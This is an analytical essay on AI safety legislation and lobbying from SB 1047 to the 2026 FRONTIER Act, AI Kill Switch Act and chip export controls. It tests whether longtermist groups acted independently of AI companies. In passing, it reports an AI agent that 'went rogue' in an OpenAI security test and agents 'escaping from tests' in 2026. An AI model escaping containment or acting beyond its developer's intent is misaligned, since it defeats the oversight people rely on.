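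People in the AI safety movement also disagreed with Anthropic. A forum comment, *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, called the July letter's proposal for "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement" "particularly concerning". The commenter worried about losing the power to make companies act before a disaster, as someone who believed in a 10% chance of catastrophe would. Kwak found belief and friendship hard to tell apart, but here they led to different positions. The bill's sponsors had backed stricter text for months without Anthropic's support, then accepted a compromise in August.

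Accepting the August text has an innocent explanation. The Action Fund's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said after the vote that people would be "safer with SB 1047", and an advocate who thinks so should take a milder law over nothing, though the sponsors ended up with no law. A captured group and a pragmatic one would both have accepted the August text, so it is hard to tell them apart. A sponsor that had demanded the Division back and risked losing the bill would have given much clearer evidence of independence.

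### Hendrycks and the auditors

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and helped draft the bill, was easier for opponents to criticize because he had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a start-up that tests AI systems for weaknesses and launched publicly in July 2024. Opponents pointed out that a law requiring audits would create customers for a company like his. Hendrycks then gave up his shares. He also advised Musk's xAI for a salary of one dollar and no equity.

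The complaint was fair at the time, because somebody who helps to write a law should not own a company that may sell services under it. He removed his direct financial interest by giving up the shares, though only after the criticism, and he still had friends at the firm. But the bill's drafting history suggests that the business did not shape it. Until the June hearing, the bill made accreditation of auditors optional and did not require anyone to hire one, and the committee's staff presented compulsory audits as their own amendment. The market would also have been small. If ten developers had each paid $1 million a year, auditors would have shared $10 million, and large accounting firms would have wanted some of it. Investors in Andreessen Horowitz's portfolio, who did not sell their shares, had far more money at stake in opposing the bill.

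### Harms the bill left alone

SB 1047 did not address deepfakes, biased hiring software or lost jobs. Its definition of critical harm left out nearly all the damage Myers West had in mind when she called existential risk a distraction. The sponsors chose that scope, as the distraction argument predicts.

This case offers less support for the broader claim that legislators would neglect present harms as a result. In his veto message, Newsom noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the preceding 30 days, and that the legislature had sent him proposals on misinformation, privacy and jobs in the same session. Those laws may be too weak, but SB 1047 did not stop them from passing. Consumer Watchdog reported that AB 2930, a bill against discriminatory algorithms, was weakened at about the same time as SB 1047. AB 2930 did not become law that year. Its author,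 Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, also chaired the committee that had strengthened SB 1047 in June, and businesses opposed AB 2930 as well. SB 1047 may still have taken up journalists' and lobbyists' time that AB 2930 needed, but the voting record can't settle that.

The two concerns also shared supporters. Calvin told KQED that nobody had to believe in a murderous AI to back the bill, and a union, a Latino community foundation and a campaign for economic security supported it. Two digital rights groups offered conditional support.

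### How far the case moves each accusation

Under Andreessen's version of the argument, longtermists would resist exemptions for small developers and restrict open-weight models of every size. But the Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, which exempted every developer spending less than $100 million on a model and covered only the most capable open-weight models. The Action Fund also backed liability, whereas a company that wanted a barrier to competitors without risk to itself would prefer detailed rules. Large developers, which should have welcomed the bill if Andreessen were right, either fought it or complained about it.

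The claim that the sponsor wanted weak rules is also wrong on its main point, since the sponsor asked for binding duties and penalties while companies cited voluntary commitments. Critics are right that the bill became weaker and that the sponsor kept supporting it, but companies pushed for the changes and the sponsor did not propose them. Newsom's veto led to a lighter successor, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025 while criticising the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates".

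The single-company version and the independence hypothesis are closer. Suppose that these two and the entry-barrier version each start with a probability of one third. A group that serves one company might have a 30% chance of sponsoring a bill before that company accepts the terms, an independent group 60%, and a group that wants to shield the largest firms from start-ups 10%. Since the sponsors did this, the entry-barrier version falls to 10%, the single-company version falls to 30%, and independence rises to 60%. These are guesses, and someone who thinks the sponsors expected Anthropic to accept the terms by August could considerably raise the 30% chance assigned to a group that serves one company. The two explanations would then be nearly level, and only a measure that Anthropic opposed to the end would separate them.

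## Positions on other AI laws, from the EU AI Act to federal preemption

OpenAI registered lobbyists against SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later it praised three state laws that make AI companies publish safety plans and report accidents, and wanted Congress to build on them. Longtermist groups had asked for such laws all along. Either the company had given way or the laws had become mild enough to suit it, and comparing successive drafts of the laws helps show which.

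### The European rules

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI by its use. It set strict duties for systems used in hiring or credit but had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can do many things. The Future of Life Institute lobbied to bring these models under the Act. But OpenAI told officials in a 2022 paper, later obtained by *Time*, that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Google and Microsoft wanted the heaviest duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use, who would usually have been one of their customers.

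Late in the negotiations, in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. Companies also preferred a code, while the longtermist group wanted binding rules, contrary to AlgorithmWatch's complaint. Mistral, a French start-up less than a year old, was among the companies that lobbied hardest against rules on models. This fits Andreessen's view that small firms fear costs that Google could easily bear. The final Act exempted open-weight models, Mistral's speciality, from some duties unless they posed a systemic risk.

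*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the EU AI Act's thresholds. Developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations must evaluate them, reduce their risks, protect them from attack and report serious incidents. Between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, developers need only keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. The EU's AI Office can also move a smaller model into the stricter class, a power that would have addressed Newsom's main objection to SB 1047. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

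The Act leaves the details to a code of practice that companies sign voluntarily. A company that refuses must still satisfy the Act another way, so the code is stricter than the self-regulation the three governments wanted. The main dispute was over whether to require outside evaluators. Companies said this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the working group on reducing technical risks, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The final text requires an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the company cannot find qualified experts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed in 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

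The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which American frontier bills leave out, so lobbying over general-purpose models did not narrow the Act to catastrophic risks. European legislators never considered a shutdown requirement or obligations for cloud companies, and experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome.

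### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After his veto, Newsom commissioned a report from academic experts, which in June 2025 recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of the report. The bill's sponsors were Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. The Secure AI Project has a clear tie to longtermism through its co-founder Nick Beckstead, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the importance of the far future and later ran Bankman-Fried's Future Fund.

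SB 53 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and assess each new model for catastrophic risk. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. Fines are at most $1 million per violation. The law has no duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a dangerous model and no shutdown requirement. Legislators added mandatory outside audits in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote, so a developer only has to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator.

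Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before the legislature passed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement as already compliant. Meta called the bill a step in the right direction, while technology trade associations opposed it. In the final weeks before the bill became law, OpenAI served a subpoena on Encode, one of its sponsors, and on Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, who said it demanded his private messages about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, whom it was fighting in court, was funding its critics. The subpoena suggests that Encode was not a front group for OpenAI. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it has been in force since January.

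New York's RAISE Act started out stricter. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Encode supported it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the bill was too broad and that large fines for technical violations could threaten smaller companies. The objection about smaller companies was weak, because the bill covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on computing. Partners at Andreessen Horowitz also attacked the bill.

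Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill had also lost its whistleblower protections and its requirement for audits, which CSIS says met fierce opposition. New York still requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

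CSIS estimates that these laws cover very few companies. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, which the European rules would also cover. Anthropic evidently considered itself covered by SB 53, since in December 2025 it published a document explaining how it would comply. Epoch's figures alone would suggest that Anthropic had endorsed a law that bound two of its rivals and not itself, which would be strong support for the single-company version, but developers rarely disclose how much computing they use.

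### Illinois and the liability shield

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic openly backed rival bills in Illinois. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February. The bill covered disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land. A developer that had published its safety and transparency reports would not have been liable for such a disaster unless it had caused it intentionally or recklessly, so proving ordinary carelessness would not have been enough.

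Anthropic told *Wired* that it opposed the bill, and it supported SB 3261 instead (Hoodline, 2026). SB 3261 would have required a public safety and child protection plan and a system for reporting incidents, and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026). The Secure AI Project also opposed the liability shield. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, said that 90% of the Illinois residents it polled were against exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). Poll respondents tend to oppose exempting companies from anything, so the figure is a poor guide to how voters would judge the shield's conditions.

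The shield covered any model that cost more than $100 million in computing, so Anthropic was opposing a protection it would probably have shared with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. It may have had selfish reasons, since a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals gains when careless developers have to pay. Anthropic also gave up little by opposing SB 3444, which experts told Fortune was unlikely to pass.

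A third bill, SB 315, passed the Illinois legislature in May with broad support (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it into law on 6 July. It requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and submit to an independent audit every year (ABC7 Chicago 2026, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*). Illinois thus enacted the audits that California and New York had dropped. Pritzker said that Congress had not acted because many of its members were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Opponents said that the law "picks winners" (Reed 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*), which is the entry-barrier accusation.

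A week later OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, praised Illinois for requiring independent verification. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) also warned against "policy creep" if other states added provisions, and wanted the government to prevent harm rather than rely mainly on accountability afterwards. Together with OpenAI's support for SB 3444, this comes close to Yandle's prediction that an established firm will want one national code and few lawsuits. The accusation against longtermists does not follow, because a longtermist group opposed the part that would have kept victims out of court.

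### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to agree. Dario Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times*, and Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigned against it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

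Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defence bill, and gave up in December. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* describes Americans for Responsible Innovation as a dominant group on one side of this fight, with money from donor networks aligned with effective altruism. The group's president, Brad Carson, also runs the Public First network. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, said both sides were "kind of dug in".

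President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold federal money from states with "onerous" ones. Free-market groups supported temporary preemption, and R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked Congress to enact it. In March the White House proposed that states should not regulate AI development, because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", but could keep general laws that prevent fraud and protect children, Biometric Update reported.

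The administration also put pressure on individual states. A frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, died in the state senate after the White House called it unfixable in a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting senator. In April, Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over a law on discrimination by automated systems. The Justice Department joined the suit, and a court blocked enforcement within days, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Musk had publicly supported SB 1047 two years earlier, which shows that a developer may support one state AI law and sue over another.

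By June the argument had shifted to what Congress would enact in exchange for overriding the states. OpenAI published a federal blueprint based on the state laws one day after an executive order on advanced AI and in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan (Khan (2026), *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The draft, the Great American AI Act, combined federal duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year ban on state regulation of AI model development. It would have overridden a California law that requires companies to disclose summaries of their training data. Industry groups, civil society and labour all found reasons to oppose it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft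 proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told Gizmodo that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up child safety and civil rights laws for nothing.

The draft tested whether longtermists would accept strong rules on catastrophe and let other state protections go, as the distraction version predicts. The Institute for Law & AI was a good candidate to make that trade because it began as the Legal Priorities Project, which had an openly longtermist research agenda. Its researcher Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, nevertheless judged it "net-negative as written" because its preemption was too sweeping. The independence hypothesis predicted opposition unless the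 federal rules were as strict as the state laws they replaced, and Bullock's standard was, if anything, higher.

Anthropic took a similar line that month, asking Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. Because the company and the longtermist group agreed, their positions on preemption don't show whether the single-company version is right or longtermists were independent. They do count against the weak-rule version, which predicted that longtermists would accept preemption with little to replace the state laws. Leading the Future's position was closer to that, and by October Hashim and Irwin thought it "untenable" because voters wanted regulation.

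### Two federal bills from July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan reworked the safety part of their draft for seven weeks and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, which has three tiers. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report when it releases one. A developer with revenue above $50 million that has spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending above $10 billion must also give a federally licensed verifier continuing access to its records. Thresholds like these put the greatest burden on the richest companies, the opposite of what Andreessen feared.

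The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state law grants. A suspension could last 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days, renewable, on a full one. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. In return, states could not add their own rules on transparency, audits or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the laws this clause targets. Laws protecting children and rules on how businesses use AI would stay in force.

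Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*, but he also listed flaws he wanted fixed. Calvin said that important issues remained. AVERI, a research institute that works on auditing AI, asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Otherwise, a company could be bound by neither set of laws during the 180 days the Commerce Department would have to write the rules on frameworks and auditors.

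Mowshowitz asked in 2024 whether OpenAI would support a federal law otherwise identical to SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act is the nearest thing to a test so far. Before its introduction, Lehane called many provisions of the June draft "thoughtful and worthy of support" and said companies should meet clear requirements for audits, incident reporting, security standards and whistleblower protections. He did not ask for a duty of reasonable care, which was the core of SB 1047. So OpenAI's 2024 request for federal rules was more than a delaying tactic, but the company wanted different rules.

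The bill's sponsors promised one national standard in place of a patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. If the bill does not pass before the present Congress ends in early January, it will have to be reintroduced.

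On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order developers to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents went rogue in a security test.

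SB 1047 contained a shutdown duty, and CSIS notes that none of the later state frontier bills copied it. The duty has returned in Congress in the Kill Switch Act, which has a Republican co-sponsor. The summer's accidents did more to bring it back than any lobby did. The bill conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make Commerce Department orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act has not passed, and it is little evidence for or against the accusations.

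### The allegation that Anthropic lobbied both ways

Critics within effective altruism allege that Anthropic has worked to weaken or kill strong safety laws while presenting itself as a supporter of regulation. They cite its lobbying in the EU and on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act. They say the company resisted enforcement before harm occurs, mandatory safety plans, an independent agency and whistleblower protections. They also say it opposed a requirement that cloud companies identify their customers because Amazon, an Anthropic investor, disliked the idea.

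Part of this is on the public record, in Anthropic's letters on SB 1047 and Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act. The model law that Anthropic published in July 2025 is also mild. CSIS compared nine frameworks and placed it among the lightest, along with the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024. CSIS was surprised that the model law didn't require protection for model weights, which nearly every other framework requires.

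Anthropic argues in the letters and statements that the science of AI safety is too young for detailed mandates. It wants laws that require companies to disclose what they do but leave them free to improve their methods. CSIS defends light frameworks in general on similar grounds, and support for them may reflect a wish for flexibility more than a wish to avoid safety work. Some of the allegations also look weaker now. The model law makes safety plans mandatory and protects whistleblowers, two things Anthropic allegedly opposed. The claim about Amazon depends on private conversations that outsiders cannot check, and the final version of SB 1047 still included the duty on cloud companies.

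Anthropic's record looks more like a consistent preference for rules it already follows than like deception. Publishing a safety plan adds almost no work for the company, which has published one since 2023. The preference has limits, since Anthropic also opposed the ten-year ban and the Illinois shield, either of which would have spared it trouble. But a group that simply followed Anthropic's advice would end up with laws that require little more than disclosure, and critics are right to watch for that.

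### Why disclosure was easier to accept than liability

The penalties explain much of the industry's response to these laws. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue. The European maximum for the same company is $300 million, and court damages have no cap. If a developer sees a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that a court will hold it responsible for a $10 billion disaster, its expected cost is $10 million a year, ten times the maximum SB 53 fine, and the disaster itself could bankrupt it.

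That calculation depends on the company's own view of the risk. If its managers thought the chance was one in a million, liability would cost the company an expected $10,000 a year, which is hardly worth lobbying against. Fierce opposition to liability therefore suggests that they do not think the chance is negligible, though they may only fear that a jury would blame them for somebody else's crime, rather than expect their models to kill people.

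Disclosure laws also mostly require what large developers already do. Twenty companies had promised at Seoul to write and publish safety frameworks, and California and New York made that promise a legal duty. CSIS finds that the state laws that passed were modest ones that mirror industry practice, while the most demanding bills failed. Companies can also offer a uniform disclosure rule in Washington as the standard that should replace state laws. The Illinois shield would even have given companies immunity in return for disclosure.

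Audits show how much the industry's view of a rule can change. Companies fought compulsory audits in New York and disliked them in Europe, but by July 2026 OpenAI was recommending them nationwide in the United States. By then Illinois already required them by law, and AI agents were escaping from tests. An audit also lets the company decide whether to release a model, while a court applying a duty of care might not.

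### Where longtermist groups settled for less

| Measure | Longtermist groups | Companies | How the text changed | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Future of Life Institute for | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral against strict duties; most later signed the code, Meta refused | Gained rules on models | In force, with fines since August |
| SB 53, California | Encode and Secure AI Project sponsored it | Anthropic for; OpenAI wanted other rules to count; trade associations against | Gained, then lost, audits | In force |
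| RAISE Act, New York | Encode for | Anthropic critical, then favourable; OpenAI favourable at signing; Andreessen Horowitz against | Lost its ban on dangerous releases, audits and whistleblower rules | Starts January 2027 |
| SB 3444, Illinois | Secure AI Project against | OpenAI for; Anthropic against | Little change | Overtaken by SB 315 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Secure AI Now approving | OpenAI approving | Kept audits | Signed in July |
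| Ten-year ban on state laws | Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation against | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for; Anthropic against | Senate removed it | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act | Institute for Law & AI and Encode favourable, with reservations | OpenAI favourable to the earlier draft | Narrower preemption, stronger audits | In committee |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No clear record | No clear record | None | Not passed |

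The weak-rule version fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act best. Longtermist groups accepted a California law with no duty of care and kept supporting New York's after it lost its ban on dangerous releases. As a result, none of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 forbids a company from releasing a model it knows is dangerous. The White House's policy on testing was weaker still. After Anthropic's Mythos model proved able in April to find thousands of software vulnerabilities, officials discussed making companies prove that such models were safe before release, but their June order made testing voluntary.

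The sponsors settled for less than they had asked for. SB 53 came a year after a veto by the same governor who would have to sign it, and in New York, Hochul demanded the changes. The groups also kept pressing after the laws passed, whereas an organisation working for the companies would have declared the matter closed. The rules have since become stricter, with compulsory audits in Illinois and emergency powers in the FRONTIER Act, though probably more because of accidents than advocacy.

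The EU AI Act, the Illinois liability shield and the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws all count against the weak-rule version, because in each case the longtermist side wanted binding rules or liability and large developers wanted less.

The single-company version fits SB 53 best, since the sponsors produced a law close to Anthropic's own model text and Anthropic endorsed it. It can also explain the Illinois shield and the fight over preemption, but only in that Anthropic and the longtermist groups were on the same side. It fits the RAISE Act poorly, because Encode supported the bill while one of Anthropic's founders was publicly criticising it, and a group that took its lead from the company would more likely have stayed quiet. SB 1047 left the odds at 2 to 1 for independence. If a group serving Anthropic had a 40% chance of backing the RAISE Act's June text and an independent group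 had a 70% chance, Encode's support would raise those odds to 3.5 to 1. But Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, which the June text resembled, so the two chances should probably be closer together. Anthropic also came round to the RAISE Act after the text changed. None of these laws is one that longtermist groups supported and Anthropic opposed to the end.

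## Compute governance and chip export controls

Most laws on frontier models apply above a threshold of computing power, set at 10^26 operations in SB 1047 and its successors and 10^25 in Europe. These thresholds are the simplest form of compute governance, the oversight of AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Other forms restrict who may buy or rent chips, and the boldest proposals limit how many anyone may link together. Researchers with longtermist funding did much of the early work on these ideas. The industry disagrees about them more sharply than about any bill, because keeping American chips out of China reduces Nvidia's sales but slows the Chinese competitors of OpenAI and Anthropic.

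### What chips offer a regulator

Anyone can copy data, an algorithm or a trained model at almost no cost, and nobody can recall the copies. A chip is an object that somebody has to make, ship and plug in. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, rest their case on four properties of chips:

- Chips are detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity.
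- They are excludable, meaning that a government can keep them from a particular buyer.
- They are quantifiable, since officials can count chips and work out how many operations they perform.
- Few firms make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. Finishing 10^26 operations in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) would then take roughly 32,000 chips, since 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000. With servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes, which a power company would notice. A run of 10^24 operations would need only about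 320 chips in the same time, and those could go unnoticed in an ordinary data centre.

A government that tracks chips can learn about the largest AI projects but very little about small ones. Sastry and colleagues concede that specialised models trained with little computing could be dangerous, and that better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability. Newsom made much the same objection to SB 1047.

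### From Oxford to the 2024 paper

In 2018 Allan Dafoe, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published a research agenda that helped define AI governance as a field. The institute's AI governance programme became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in 2021. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, an American researcher outside the Oxford group, with being among the first to draw attention to the role of chips, also in 2018.

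"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" has 19 authors. Four listed GovAI as an affiliation and five listed OpenAI, including the first author, Girish Sastry. One of the five, Cullen O'Keefe, also belonged to the Institute for Law & AI, which has longtermist roots. A critic could fairly call the paper a policy blueprint that a frontier developer's staff helped to write. According to the paper, authorship implied neither agreement with every claim nor any employer's endorsement, and the authors differed widely over which measures, if any, would be desirable.

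The paper discusses measures that a company seems unlikely to want, including physical limits on how many chips can work together, shared control over risky training runs, and changes to the overall pace of AI progress. Any of these could have stopped OpenAI's next model. The paper also argues that governments should leave small-scale computing alone and warns that control over chips could concentrate power, which is the reverse of what Andreessen's account predicts. But discussing these measures committed nobody to adopting them, and OpenAI did not ask Congress to cap its own training.

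### The instruments, from reporting to hardware limits

Reporting thresholds burden the industry least, since complying takes a frontier developer a few staff and some loss of secrecy. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the federal government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, though state laws on frontier models still use that threshold.

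Know-your-customer rules make cloud companies check who is renting their chips, as banks check who is opening an account. Without them, a firm that cannot legally buy a chip can rent one under another name. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the smaller "neo-cloud" firms that rent out Nvidia chips have to do the checks. An international registry, another idea in the 2024 paper, would record who owns each advanced chip.

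Location checks show whether a chip is still where its buyer promised to keep it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it, and the server times the exchange. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China. The check does not identify who is using the chip, so a regulator worried about renting also needs customer checks.

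The most intrusive policy tools would change what the hardware can do. Frontier models are trained on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If chips could communicate quickly only within small groups, their owner could still run finished models, but training a very large one would be extremely slow. Under multiparty control, a large training run could start only after several parties, perhaps a developer and two governments, had each supplied a key. Sastry and colleagues say some of these ideas still need fundamental research.

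| Instrument | Who bears most of the cost | Effect on American frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting thresholds | Frontier developers | Slight |
| Customer checks | Cloud companies | Slight |
| Chip registry | Chipmakers and data-centre owners | Slight, unless a treaty uses it |
| Location checks | Chipmakers | None at home |
| Limits on linking chips, shared keys | Frontier developers | Could stop their largest runs |
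| Export controls | Chipmakers, foreign cloud companies, Chinese developers | A gain |

Export controls are the only instrument in the table that clearly benefits American developers, and they are the one that Washington has pursued hardest.

### How longtermist money reached export policy

The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing *Wired*, traces much of the work to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and at the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute and later ran the RAND Corporation. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND. This fact is unflattering to Transformer's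 own main funder, which makes the account more credible.

The think tanks supplied people and analysis. CSET's researchers had spent years mapping the supply chain and finding the points that a few allied firms controlled. Longtermists also supplied vocabulary. After ChatGPT appeared, officials worried that the first country to build artificial general intelligence would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase that Bostrom had used in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Longtermists thus helped to frame AI as a race, though most of them would call such a race dangerous.

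It is harder to say how much the policy depended on longtermists. A national commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had also recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. The official justification for the 2022 rules was Chinese military power, which plenty of people in Washington accepted as a reason without any longtermist argument. Kwak's remark that regulatory decisions are always overdetermined applies here. The controls came a month before ChatGPT, when Anthropic had nothing on sale, so it is unlikely that many people designed them to protect its market.

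### The law up to December 2026

Successive administrations have tightened and loosened the controls ever since. Since November 2023, a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China has needed a licence even for chips it keeps outside China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restated this rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits. Three months later it quietly reversed course (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

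In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). This gave the government a financial interest in sales it was supposed to regulate. A rule of 15 January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including enough supply for American customers, independent testing in the United States and checks on remote users. Chinese importers must also vet their own customers, in case one of them rents the chips to a military supplier or another barred firm (Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, the rule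 also capped volumes at 50%, and the House passed a bill against remote access the same month by 369 votes to 22.

That bill addressed an obvious gap. A Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced Nvidia chip could rent time on one outside China (TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026)). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to firms in restricted countries (Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026)). Trump was then preparing to meet Xi Jinping (Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026)). AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which dates the rule to 19 November, reports that shipments already on their way may finish by 21 December and that providers have until 17 February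 2027 to get a licence or cut off access.

The parts of compute governance that constrain China have become law, but those that would constrain OpenAI, Google or Anthropic remain proposals. No comparable federal rule limits what an American developer may train.

### What Nvidia lost, and what it asked for

Nvidia's losses are clearest in the case of the H20 decision. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments in the quarter to April 2025. According to The Decoder, it also lost $2.5 billion in sales, about 5% of what its revenue would otherwise have been. Huang said a $50 billion Chinese market was now closed to American industry.

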